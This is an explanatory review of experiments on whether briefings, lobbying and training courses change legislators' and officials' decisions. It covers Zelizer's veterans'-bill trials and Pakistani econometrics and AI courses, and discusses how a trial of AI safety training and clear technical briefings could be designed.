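In early 2015, Adam Zelizer, a doctoral student at Columbia University, became an unpaid intern in the legislature of a southern US state that he doesn't name. Its members are part-time and have few staff. He worked for the Veterans Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of legislators with no formal power over bills. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes how he prepared one-page reports on 16 bills about veterans and met 76 of the 99 members of the lower house to discuss four bills each.

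One of the bills concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying once a student had completed 120 credit hours. Students training to be military officers take extra courses, which counted towards the limit, so they could lose two semesters of funding. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer's page gave the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. It named the bill's sponsors but not the other politicians or interest groups that supported it.

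Zelizer chose four of the 16 bills at random for each of the 76 legislators and offered a briefing on those four only. This produced 304 pairs of legislator and bill with a briefing and 912 without. He could then compare how the same legislator acted on bills with and without a briefing, so differences between legislators in party, diligence or feelings about veterans would not affect the result. Some bills are more popular than others, but because the briefings were assigned at random, the popular bills should have been spread fairly evenly between the two groups. Nobody refused a briefing, so refusals did not bias the comparison. Zelizer briefed 74 legislators in person and one by phone, and briefed an assistant to the remaining one.

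The main outcome was cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimates the effect at 5.0 points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 8.4. He also describes it as a 60% increase, which is accurate but sounds larger. The briefings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, or roughly one for every five meetings, which is a good result for the time spent because each meeting took only about 15 minutes.

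Zelizer infers that lack of information prevented about 40% of the cosponsorships legislators would otherwise have made. This assumes that one short meeting told them everything they needed to know, and he didn't test what they had understood. He may only have reminded them that the bills existed. He argues against this by pointing out that the effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which everyone would have heard of by then, as for those that died in committee. But a reminder could still have helped, because legislators may pay more attention to a bill that somebody has come to their office to discuss.

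There is much less evidence on votes. Only six of the 16 bills came to a vote, and only one met any opposition. That bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings criticized. Zelizer's percentages work out to yes votes from 16 of the 21 legislators he had briefed on the bill and 51 of the other 55. He finds it reassuring that legislators cared whether a bill was well made. But the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some of the briefed legislators may have withheld support because of a flaw that no longer existed. The numbers are small, and Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing the results, so the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, briefers who point out a flaw should also tell legislators when it has been fixed.

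### From one legislator to the next

Most members of this legislature shared a suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer suspected that information would spread within these suites. He repeated the experiment in 2016 with 81 legislators and another 16 bills, this time never briefing two officemates on the same bill. Because random assignment also determined whose officemate was briefed, he could measure how a briefing affected the officemate of the legislator who received it. The table combines both years and shows how many percentage points cosponsorship rose compared with cases in which neither the legislator nor the officemate was briefed.

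| Who had the briefing | All bills | Bills that failed in committee | Bills that reached the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| The officemate only | 3.5 | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| Both | 11.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 |

Across all bills, the effect on an officemate was nearly 80% as large as the effect on the legislator Zelizer had met. In a later interview with Grossmann (*Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, 2022), he put the figure at about 60%. The difference matters little because the data are consistent with an officemate effect anywhere from about 0.4 to 6.6 points.

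The effect on officemates appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators look to a colleague when they must soon decide. The dates fit this account. Sessions last about 14 weeks, and Zelizer gave out his reports between weeks five and eight. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) reports that the briefed legislators began adding their names around week eight or nine, and their officemates around week ten or later.

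Nobody knows how the legislator influenced the colleague across the room. The legislator might have explained the scholarship rule, or the colleague might simply have seen a friend's name on the bill and added their own. The second kind of influence spreads support without understanding, and it would probably spread a briefer's mistakes too.

The second year is weaker evidence than the combined figures suggest. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, reports that his briefings that year seemed to raise cosponsorship by 16.7 points, but that the figure falls to 4.4 after adjustment, because the random draw had happened to give him more of the popular bills. The plausible range for the adjusted estimate runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of almost 12. The estimate is encouragingly close to the first year's, but on its own it wouldn't show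 that the briefings worked.

The political scientist Christian Fong found similar evidence by studying members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session, when little else in Congress was changing. He told Grossmann that colleagues who often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over a session. They had already agreed 73% of the time, so this removed a fair share of their remaining disagreements. Committee assignments weren't random, but the timing makes it more likely that colleagues were following the new member's growing expertise.

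### The same facts from a lobbyist

Zelizer's 2016 experiment also tested briefings by an outside advocate, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and knew the legislature well. The 22 other legislators who received the same information from the advocate in person were no more likely to cosponsor the bills. Camp and colleagues, who include Zelizer, estimate a fall of 1.2 points after the advocate's briefings and a rise of 4.0 points after the staffer's. They conclude that legislators may find nonpartisan staff more credible than outside advocates.

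That is plausible, but this experiment can't establish it. The gap between the two messengers is 5.2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, because each met fewer than 30 legislators. The experiment also compares only two people, and one may have been better at explaining bills, or better liked.

The other three lobbying experiments took place between 2016 and 2018 in a northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. Lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed legislators about student aid and building grants. In the first two, they asked every legislator to tweet in support of both programmes but sent a one-page research sheet on only one of them, chosen at random. The percentages Camp and colleagues report correspond to three tweets with the sheet and six without it in the first year, and five and seven, respectively, in the second. In the third experiment,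 which had a control group that received no email, nobody in either group tweeted.

These are poor conditions for persuasion, because an email is easier to ignore than a visitor, and a legislator might support a programme without wanting to tweet about it. But the results do rule out effects as large as one that Camp and colleagues describe from an earlier experiment by Grose and colleagues. In that experiment, lobbying staff on an education budget over dinner raised legislators' public support by 12 points. Meetings in the Capitol didn't have this effect, so the dinner seems to have mattered more than the information.

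All four of Camp and colleagues' experiments also began after the bills or budget items existed. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is deciding what a bill will say. This was true of ControlAI, whose clearest achievement in Britain was drafting a bill. An experiment that counts cosponsors or tweets would not measure this kind of influence.

### Surveys, mayors and Congress

Surveys can reach many more officials than one intern, though they measure what officials say rather than what they do. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented state and local policymakers across the United States with established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Democrats and others to Republicans. Lee compared officials who had seen a finding with those who hadn't, and compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing one.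 Members of both parties moved towards the evidence, even when it challenged their side.

Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code and got almost exactly the same results, which makes a calculation error unlikely. But rerunning the code can't show whether the officials would have kept their new opinions after a call from a party leader. Officials risk nothing by changing a survey answer, and some may have guessed what the researcher hoped to see.

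*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) measured officials' actions as well as their beliefs, in experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs in response. They also valued large studies more than small ones, which suggests some ability to judge evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers told mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

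This is the best evidence that research can change policy itself, because the outcome measured was whether a policy was in use. But the conditions were unusually favourable, since legislators rarely consider a measure that attracts so few objections. A reminder letter is cheap, it brings in money, and a mayor can introduce one without winning a vote on a disputed principle.

Crowley and colleagues (2021) tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which connects researchers with US congressional offices that work on children and families. They randomly assigned both the offices and the researchers. Offices in the programme later valued research more for understanding issues than the control group did, and they introduced legislation that made more use of research. The second result doesn't rely on self-reports, but some sponsors may have used research only to defend decisions they had already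 made.

Purtle and colleagues (2022) emailed state legislators policy briefs on childhood adversity and behavioural health, and varied whether the briefs included economic evidence and data from the legislator's own state, both of which campaigners often recommend. The effect of these additions on legislators' engagement with the material differed between Democrats and Republicans, so neither improved the brief for everyone. Schiff and Schiff found no such party difference with their emails about AI. Purtle and colleagues also measured attention, so their trial doesn't show what legislators would have done with the information.

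### When politicians resist the evidence

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports what one already believes. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested for it among 954 Danish politicians. The researchers gave them figures comparing two providers of a public service and asked which had done better. Some politicians saw neutral labels for the providers, while others saw one labelled public and the other private, a choice that has long divided left and right. With the political labels, politicians were more likely to get the answer wrong when the correct one went against their existing views.

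The researchers had expected more evidence to eventually overcome this bias, but the politicians' prior views had a larger influence when they received more evidence. One possible reason is that a longer list of figures gives readers more chances to find one that fits their view. The result suggests that a longer briefing may not win over a sceptical legislator.

Zelizer's results conflict less with the Danish ones than they first appear to. His briefings mainly affected legislators who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among legislators of average closeness to the sponsor, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, while among the most distant it made little difference. Zelizer warns that information can therefore increase polarisation, by helping legislators act on their existing leanings. The bills he studied also faced almost no organised pressure. The state's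 579 registered lobbyists worked for 737 groups, none of which represented veterans. He doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a subject as well known as Obamacare.

Officials in Lee's survey accepted findings that were awkward for their own party, which complicates the idea that legislators follow the evidence on obscure subjects and their party on famous ones. The task may explain part of the difference between these officials and the Danish politicians. Lee told officials what experts had concluded, whereas the Danish politicians had to work out the conclusion from figures, which left more room for their own views. The choice between public and private services is also more central to Danish party politics than many findings on American local policy are to being a Democrat or Republican. These explanations are tentative because they come from comparing different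 studies in different countries. A direct test would give the same politicians the same kind of evidence on both an obscure and a partisan issue.

Another of Zelizer's experiments suggests that what looks like party loyalty is sometimes a lack of information. A bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. These bills gained more cosponsors and votes, with the largest gains among legislators outside the sponsor's party. Normally, legislators were less likely to support a bill from the other party, even if its sponsor's voting record was close to their own. Discussion almost eliminated this difference. Legislators who don't know what a bill does may be guessing from the sponsor's party, and can stop doing so once someone explains the bill.

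### From veterans' bills to AI bills

Many questions in AI law resemble the scholarship bill in that no party has a traditional position on them. Examples are whether developers should disclose the harness they used in a safety test, and whether the compute spent on synthetic data should count towards a threshold. A legislative researcher could explain either on one page, with the current text, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. There is no obvious reason this should work less well than it did for veterans' bills, though it would probably persuade only a few legislators at a time.

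A briefing alone is likely to have less effect on the larger questions of AI policy than on the ones Zelizer studied. The parties in Ohio's legislature already differ over who should regulate AI, and technology companies and investors are raising money to unseat politicians they consider unsupportive. A legislator deciding whether to ban superintelligence, or whether Congress should override state laws, will hear from party leaders, donors and frightened constituents as well as from whoever wrote the briefing.

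The bigger difference is in the strength of the evidence. The Brazilian mayors heard about reminder letters that researchers had already tested, and Lee chose findings that experts considered established. Nobody can offer a legislator comparable evidence that a licensing scheme would prevent a catastrophe, and specialists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. None of these experiments shows what politicians do when respected experts contradict one another. Politicians may ask better questions, or they may choose the expert who agrees with them. The Danish results make the second a serious worry, and adding more experts might make it worse.

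Some facts about AI are settled enough to treat as Lee treated his findings, but they don't determine how a legislator votes. For example, a legislator who accepts that developers can't recall published weights still has to weigh the risk of misuse against the benefits to researchers and small companies that use open models.

A good briefing on AI may also reduce support for a bill. Zelizer's briefings mostly increased support, because nearly all the bills had a popular aim and legislators were hesitating out of uncertainty. An aide who learns that a bill's definitions are circular, or that its threshold would exempt the stronger of two models, has a reason to oppose the current text.

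Zelizer's design would suit AI bills well. Many state legislatures now receive at least 16 of them in a session, the number he used. A legislature's research staff could brief each member on four of the 16, chosen at random, then ask every member a few short questions about all 16 after the session. The answers would show whether members understood the bills they were briefed on better than the others, and whether their officemates had picked up the explanation of a bill or only the position on it.

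## Does training officials change their decisions?

Training can change officials' decisions. The best evidence comes from Pakistan, where three economists ran trials of two courses, one on AI and one on statistics. A course has more time than a 15-minute briefing to teach officials a way of thinking they can use on later questions. It also has more time to pass on the teacher's priorities, which the AI trial suggests officials absorb.

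### The AI workshops

*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), registered in October 2021, is the plan for a trial that November with 300 of Pakistan's deputy ministers. In this team's studies, deputy ministers are career civil servants, not politicians. A computer would divide them at random into three groups of 100. One group would attend a workshop on how AI can help policymakers, another would attend a workshop on AI's potential harms, and the third would receive no training. The researchers would then ask the officials how useful they thought AI was for policy, and check government records for the decisions they made.

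Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, report that officials who received AI education became more willing to adopt AI and allocated more money to digitisation. Teaching on what they call "AI fairness activism" reduced both. Citizens' ratings of the officials' efforts on an online platform rose after AI education, particularly for land disputes, and fell after the fairness teaching. The summary of these results gives no effect sizes, so it supports the claim that the teaching affected budgets but can't show whether the effect was large enough to matter.

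The trial that the team reported also differs from the one it registered:

| | Plan in 2021 | Results in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical teaching | AI's potential harms or dangers | AI fairness activism |
| Assignment | Three separate groups | A second random draw for the fairness teaching |
| Officials' outcomes | Perceived benefits of AI, and policy decisions | Willingness to adopt AI, and policymaking such as funding for digitisation |
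| Citizens' ratings | Not listed | Reported |

With a second random draw, some officials can receive both kinds of teaching, some only one and some neither. This is a good way to test whether a warning weakens the effect of a favourable course, but the plan was to compare each workshop with no training. The change of subject also matters, because fairness in AI usually concerns whether a system treats different groups of people equally, and unequal treatment is only one of AI's dangers. The word "activism" suggests that the teaching encouraged officials to act. The trial therefore can't show how officials would respond to a sober account of, say, loss of control.

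There may be innocent reasons for the changes, such as a new opportunity to run the workshops differently. But registering a plan protects readers from selective reporting only if the plan is specific. "Actual policy decisions" could cover dozens of budget lines, and the researchers might have focused on digitisation because the effect appeared there. The citizens' ratings weren't in the plan. But citizens probably didn't know which workshop an official had attended, so they had no reason to give the answers the researchers wanted. It is less clear how a workshop on AI would improve the handling of a land dispute. Officials who had become keener on digital tools might have answered complaints faster, or the workshop might have made them more energetic overall.

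The registered outcomes don't include a test of what officials knew about AI. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that officials' skills and knowledge, which they call "human capital", are malleable. Their findings fit that conclusion, but the results would look the same if officials had learned only whether their teachers approved of AI.

A government that commissions a course on AI also influences later decisions, whether it intends to or not. Pakistan would probably have spent more on digitisation if all its officials had been given the favourable workshop, and less if they had been given only the fairness teaching, without anyone voting on the change. Higher spending would not necessarily have been better, since some digital projects deserve to lose their funding. Respectable courses can influence decisions in this way, as can campaigners' briefings. Stanford's boot camp for congressional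 staff, for example, spends more hours on AI's uses and effects than on how it can fail.

Other work by the team also found that officials act on what a course emphasises. In *Altruism in governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen taught Pakistan's junior deputy ministers about the usefulness of empathy. Altruism rose by at least 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are). The officials' blood donations doubled, but only when a blood bank asked for their exact blood type. They had apparently learned to help when their help was most useful. A course on AI should aim for similar selectiveness, making officials warier of weak safety claims but not of every use of AI.

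### A lottery for books

The team's econometrics trial is much better documented. Econometrics is the use of statistics to answer economic questions, and this course concentrated on how to tell whether one thing causes another. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports the trial, which the team ran with an academy that trains about 200 new deputy ministers a year, chosen from some 15,000 candidates. The participants were just entering the service, although the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as far from the beginning of their careers.

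The academy doesn't normally let researchers randomly assign officials to different training, but its usual rules no longer applied when courses moved online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The officials were also scattered across the country, which made it harder for them to share material.

People who want to learn statistics probably differ from people who don't, so the researchers first recorded officials' preferences. In October 2020, each official chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to econometrics, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book. A lottery then assigned the books, with odds that favored each official's choice. Officials who chose econometrics had a 60% chance of getting it, while those who chose self-help had an 85% chance of getting that and a 15% chance of getting econometrics. The chances of getting the chosen book differed because of problems with shipping.

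Suppose that 100 officials had chosen each book. On average, 75 would have received econometrics, including 60 who had chosen it. The other 125 would have received self-help, including 40 who had chosen econometrics. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because 80% of the first had chosen econometrics, compared with 32% of the second. If officials who chose econometrics tended to score 10 points higher in an exam, the group that received it would score 4.8 points higher on average even if the training had no effect.

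The researchers avoided this by comparing officials who had made the same choice. In simplified form, they estimated:

Outcome = α + β × Assigned + γ × Chosen + other characteristics + error

"Assigned" is 1 for officials who received econometrics training and 0 for the rest, and "Chosen" is 1 for those who had asked for the training. In the example, γ would be 10 and β, the effect of the training, would be zero.

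The training gave officials a month to write two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising their book chapter by chapter and the other applying it to their jobs. In March 2021, the writers of the best essays presented their work, and everyone watched a 30-minute lecture by an author of their book, followed by a discussion. The workshop made up 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and the top three essay writers in each group won vouchers worth $80 to $150. Because the self-help group had the same tasks and prizes, extra attention or motivation can't easily explain the differences between the groups. The plan for the AI trial lacked this safeguard in its comparisons with untrained officials, although its two workshops could be compared with each other.

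About 10% or slightly fewer of the officials who saw the lectures' web pages tried to open the lecture for the other book, and the training had less effect on them. But the training worked about equally well whether officials had chosen econometrics or self-help, and whether their mathematics marks before the course were high or low. This is encouraging for compulsory training, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

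### From exams to budgets

The econometrics group scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher in the academy's public policy assessment and 0.8 higher in research methods. If scores follow a bell curve, these gains would move an average official past about 69% and 79% of the untrained group, respectively. The academy set the assessments as part of its normal programme, so the researchers couldn't tailor them to *Mastering 'Metrics*, though the book and the research methods course both covered regression. Scores for teamwork, which the book doesn't teach, stayed the same.

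Some of the other evidence of learning is weaker. Mehmood and colleagues found that officials in the econometrics group wrote phrases such as "correlation is not causation" more often in their essays. But one essay summarised the book and the other applied its lessons to the official's job, so officials who had read a book on causation would naturally use its language. The exams are better evidence because everyone answered the same questions.

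In May 2021, about six months after the books were assigned, the researchers asked the officials to choose between two projects for schools in Kuchlak, a small town in Balochistan. One would treat children for intestinal worms, and the other would install computer labs. Officials of similar rank were facing this decision at the time. The researchers did not want to steer the officials towards the answer they expected, so they recommended the computer labs, "given IT is the future".

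Before seeing any evidence, officials in both groups thought on average that deworming would raise children's later earnings by about 5%. The researchers then showed them a randomised experiment that had found a 13% increase in hourly earnings 20 years later. Officials trained in econometrics moved their estimates towards 13%, and the share of them who chose deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came from those who had expected less than 13%. The self-help group hardly changed its estimates on average, and some of its members moved theirs further from 13%.

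This exercise was a good test of whether people respond to evidence, but it rewarded them for accepting one result. An official who understood the subject well might also have asked whether the finding would apply in Kuchlak or what the computer labs could achieve, but the exercise gave no credit for either question.

The researchers also asked how much public money officials would pay for different kinds of evidence. Compared with the self-help group, those trained in econometrics offered about $5,000 to $8,500 more for a randomised experiment, less for data comparing schools with and without deworming, and about the same for a senior official's advice. The course therefore made them more selective about evidence, which is more valuable than a general respect for research.

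Econometrics training could also have a drawback if officials applied the same standard of evidence to AI safety. Researchers can't use randomised experiments to study catastrophes, so an official who had learned to pay mainly for such experiments might undervalue the technical tests and incident reports that AI rules have to rely on. This outcome isn't inevitable, because the econometrics course didn't reduce how much importance officials gave to qualitative evidence. But a course on AI would still have to teach officials how to judge evidence when an experiment is impossible.

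### The figures in different versions

The results after a year matter most for policy, and they appeared only in later versions of the work. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, 2022) reports that, in their official duties, trained officials were twice as likely to choose policies backed by randomised experiments and tripled the funding for them. Slides with the same title from January 2023 (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023) describe the tripled amounts as funding recommendations, taken from audit reports on the officials. Making a recommendation has consequences for an official's reputation, but somebody else may reject it. The training had no effect on recommendations for policies not backed by randomised experiments.

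"Twice as likely" also refers to two different results. In the 2021 paper, it describes the choice of deworming in the researchers' exercise after six months. In the later versions, it describes a result from official duties after a year, which is much stronger evidence that training changes policy.

The exam gains are the same in 2021 and 2022, but one willingness-to-pay figure needs correcting. The paper's abstract appears to say that officials offered 300% more public money for randomised experiments and 50% less for correlational studies. In the main text, the 50% fall is in what officials would pay from their own pockets, and public money fell by 33%. The number of officials is consistent across versions. The paper gives about 200 with roughly 90% participation, and the slides give 190 out of 213.

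The researchers' choice of outcomes is harder to check. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer registered the trial reported in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2022) in December 2022, more than a year after they had written up its first results. The registration therefore can't show whether they measured other outcomes and left them out.

The same registration covers a second trial, which would help check the first. The team gave 115 tax officers the econometrics training and compared them with 115 others. They also gave officers a handout on reminder letters to taxpayers, the measure that Brazilian mayors adopted after hearing about the research. Some handouts described a randomised experiment and others a correlational study. The trial could show whether trained officers respond more to the better evidence and then collect more tax. As of January 2023, the researchers had collected the data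 but not analysed them.

### Shorter courses

Few governments will ask officials to write 3,000 words on a textbook. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026) tested a shorter form of training, a two-hour online course on using evidence. The course was adapted from one that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had developed for local politicians. The trial included 150 politicians from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The 3,500 elected officials mentioned in the paper's full title are those who answered a survey.

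Pereira and Zelizer used a simpler method than a lottery for books to separate the effect of the course from the effect of wanting to take it. They invited politicians to a series on evidence and public participation in government, and let them choose a date but not a subject. Each politician then attended, at random, either the course on evidence or one of the same length on citizens' assemblies. Everyone had wanted some training, and nobody could drop out beforehand over the subject they had been given.

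In one trial, a course on evidence improved politicians' statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political pressures still affected how they used it. The researchers registered the trial in July 2026, after it had finished, and the registry summary gives no effect sizes.

*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave less weight to small or badly chosen samples than to better evidence, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Nobody seems to have given policymakers a similar objective test on AI.

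*Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) reports a larger headline result from the Inter-American Development Bank's trial of an online course in behavioural economics. The trial randomly assigned public officials in Latin America and the Caribbean to take a seven-question test either before or after the course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher.

That is a large gain, but it is weak evidence about later decisions. The officials had just finished a course on the subject and may forget some of it. Part of the test measured which approach to policy they preferred, so higher scores may partly reflect agreement with the course. Dropouts could also inflate the gain, because officials who quit halfway never take the later test, and those who remain may be more able. This is less of a worry because the results held up when the researchers compared the same people's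 scores over time. The researchers leave the effect on policy to future research.

In Britain, the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report* describes a randomised trial of a course that prepares government analysts to teach their colleagues about evaluation. The trial's two main outcomes were participants' confidence in delivering training and the size of their professional networks, and knowledge was a secondary outcome. The main outcomes are reasonable for a course that trains teachers, but teachers who become more confident without learning much could spread mistakes widely.

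### Training judges to use AI

The largest trial concerns judges, who mostly apply rules instead of writing them. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built on Pakistani law, with training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Because the first two groups both had the tool, comparing them shows what the training on using it added.

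Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. They asked it more often to improve or summarise text, and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are a greater risk and checking takes longer. The researchers saw this in records of the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT, rather than relying on the judges' own accounts.

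This is some of the best evidence that training officials in AI can improve their judgement about when to trust a system. It also suggests that general lessons on technology don't replace practice with the tool they will use. But a judge could become very good at recognizing where a chatbot makes mistakes without knowing anything about how to regulate its developer.

Courts with more exposure to trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3%, while appeals fell slightly. This evidence comes from comparing districts, so it is less direct than the comparison of individual judges' habits. Appeals are an imperfect measure of quality because someone who receives a bad judgment may be unable to afford an appeal.

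The table shows the kinds of outcome each trial measured:

| Training | Knowledge | Attitude | Decision or behaviour | Result for the public | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI workshops | – | Willingness to adopt AI | Funding for digitisation | Citizens' ratings | Unclear |
| Econometrics | Exams | Importance of quantitative evidence | Budget recommendations | – | One year |
| Evidence, for local politicians | Statistical literacy | Willingness to pay for evidence | – | – | Unclear |
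| Behavioural economics | Seven-question test | Preferred approach to policy | – | – | End of the course |
| JudgeGPT | – | Views of AI at work | Use of the tool | Cases resolved and appeals | At least three months |

The econometrics trial is the strongest evidence that training changes policy decisions, because the same officials did better in exams and later made different recommendations. The AI workshops are closer to the subject and may have affected citizens, but they are weaker evidence because they lack effect sizes and a test of knowledge. The development bank's gain of 0.87 in test scores is the largest here, but a smaller gain that lasted a year would be more useful to a government.

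### What a trial of AI safety training would need

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of whether AI safety training improves policymakers' decisions. A change in support for regulation wouldn't show that the training had worked, because a frightening course could raise support, or one enthusiastic about AI could lower it, without improving anyone's understanding of AI.

It would be better to test whether officials can tell sound claims from flawed ones. Researchers could show them a set of developers' claims that a system is safe, half of them backed by good tests and half by tests with a serious weakness. These invented figures show how the results might look:

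| | Accepts sound claims | Accepts flawed claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| After a frightening course | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| After an enthusiastic course | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| After a course that improves judgement | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The first two courses change how much officials trust developers without making them better at judging the evidence. The test should also include both sound and flawed claims that a system is dangerous, so that officials can't do well just by distrusting companies. Officials should retake the test six months or a year later, with new examples.

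Researchers would then need to look at what the officials did at work, such as the questions they put to developers, the conditions they wrote into contracts and the amendments they drafted. Specialists who didn't know which officials had taken the course could judge whether each question or condition would reveal a weakness in a developer's evidence. This would be slower than counting budget recommendations, but an official who asks for the right test may be doing a better job than one who only spends more on safety.

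Training's effects on the public would be the hardest to measure, because serious AI incidents are rare. Suppose that each official had a 1% chance a year of being responsible for a system that caused one, and that training halved the risk. In a year, researchers would expect 0.75 incidents among 150 trained officials and 1.5 among 150 untrained officials, a difference they couldn't tell from luck. A realistic exercise, in which officials review a proposal with a hidden safety flaw, would give researchers more to measure.

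Even for test scores, the trial would need more people than most of these studies had. For two groups of n officials each, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

A trial with 100 officials in each group, as planned for the AI workshops, could reliably detect an effect no smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require almost 400 officials in each group. Mehmood and colleagues report a minimum of 0.23 for their econometrics trial, which had about 200 officials in total. That is possible only if other information about the officials predicts most of the variation in their results. The exam gains in that trial exceed both 0.23 and 0.4. A short course on AI safety would probably have a smaller effect, so several governments might have to run the trial together.

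The comparison group should take an equally long course on another subject, as the local politicians did. The researchers should also register the syllabus along with the outcomes before they start, because replacing a session on AI's dangers with one on fairness activism changes what the trial tests, even if every measurement stays the same.

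## What makes a technical explanation clear without making it wrong?

A reader can follow an explanation and still form a false belief, often without noticing. People who write AI briefings can reduce this risk by learning which wordings readers have misunderstood before. Much of the research on such wordings comes from climate science, which has produced summaries for governments since 1990. Most of the people tested were members of the public, so the results apply to legislators and their staff only by analogy.

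### Plain words and technical terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes a "summary for policymakers" with each major report. *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage* (Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues, 2016) compared these summaries with press coverage from 1990 to 2014. The summaries stayed hard to read, despite the IPCC's efforts to communicate better. Coverage in quality newspapers became easier to read, but also more emotive.

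Measures of readability usually count the lengths of words and sentences. One of the best known, the Flesch reading ease score, is:

Score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch reading ease scale, a higher score means easier text, and plain English scores about 60 to 70. Two invented answers to how an AI model gets its behaviour show that a false sentence can score higher than a true one. The false answer, "Staff type the rules in by hand", has seven words of one syllable each and scores 115. The true answer, "Developers train the model on examples", has six words and 12 syllables and scores 32. The formula is meant for longer passages, so it exaggerates the difference here, but an editor who trusted it would replace the true answer with the false one.

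Familiar words can also mislead, because readers are less likely to look up a word they think they know. In *Public understanding of climate change terminology*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 US residents about climate terms and found that "mitigation" was among the hardest to understand. AI researchers use several ordinary words in technical senses. A lawyer on a legislator's staff, for example, may reasonably take "agent" to mean a person authorised to act for somebody else.

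A technical term is worth keeping if the reader will meet it again in a bill or a hearing. A briefing on a state AI law should define "training compute" and use it instead of the vaguer "computing power". It can usually omit terms that only researchers use.

Some blunt words aren't jargon, and softening them changes the claim. García Martínez kept "extinction" in ControlAI's statement because the experts had used it. "Serious harm" would have been more comfortable but less accurate about what they had said. Nobody tested whether a gentler version would have won more signatures.

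### Analogies

An analogy explains something new through something readers already know, but it may also suggest similarities the writer doesn't intend. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a report that described crime in an imaginary city as either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. People were more likely to suggest enforcement after reading the beast version and social reform after reading the virus version. Steen and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with extra comparison groups and found no such effect, so a single metaphor probably affects opinion less than the first study suggested.

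Even if an analogy doesn't change opinions, it can teach something false. Suppose a briefing compares a model's weights to a secret recipe. The comparison explains well why a developer can't recall weights it has published, because anyone with a copy of a recipe can keep cooking from it. But nobody can see what a model will do by reading its weights, while a cook can read a recipe and see what the dish contains. A legislator who remembered the comparison might vote for a law that relies on inspectors reading the weights. The writer can prevent this by adding that, unlike a recipe, the weights don't show a reader what the result will be.

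### Words and numbers for probability

The IPCC uses a fixed set of words for probability, each with a numerical meaning:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probability they thought sentences from the panel's 2007 report conveyed. Most answers didn't match the official meanings. They also varied with people's views on climate change, so vague words left room for readers to interpret them in line with what they already believed.

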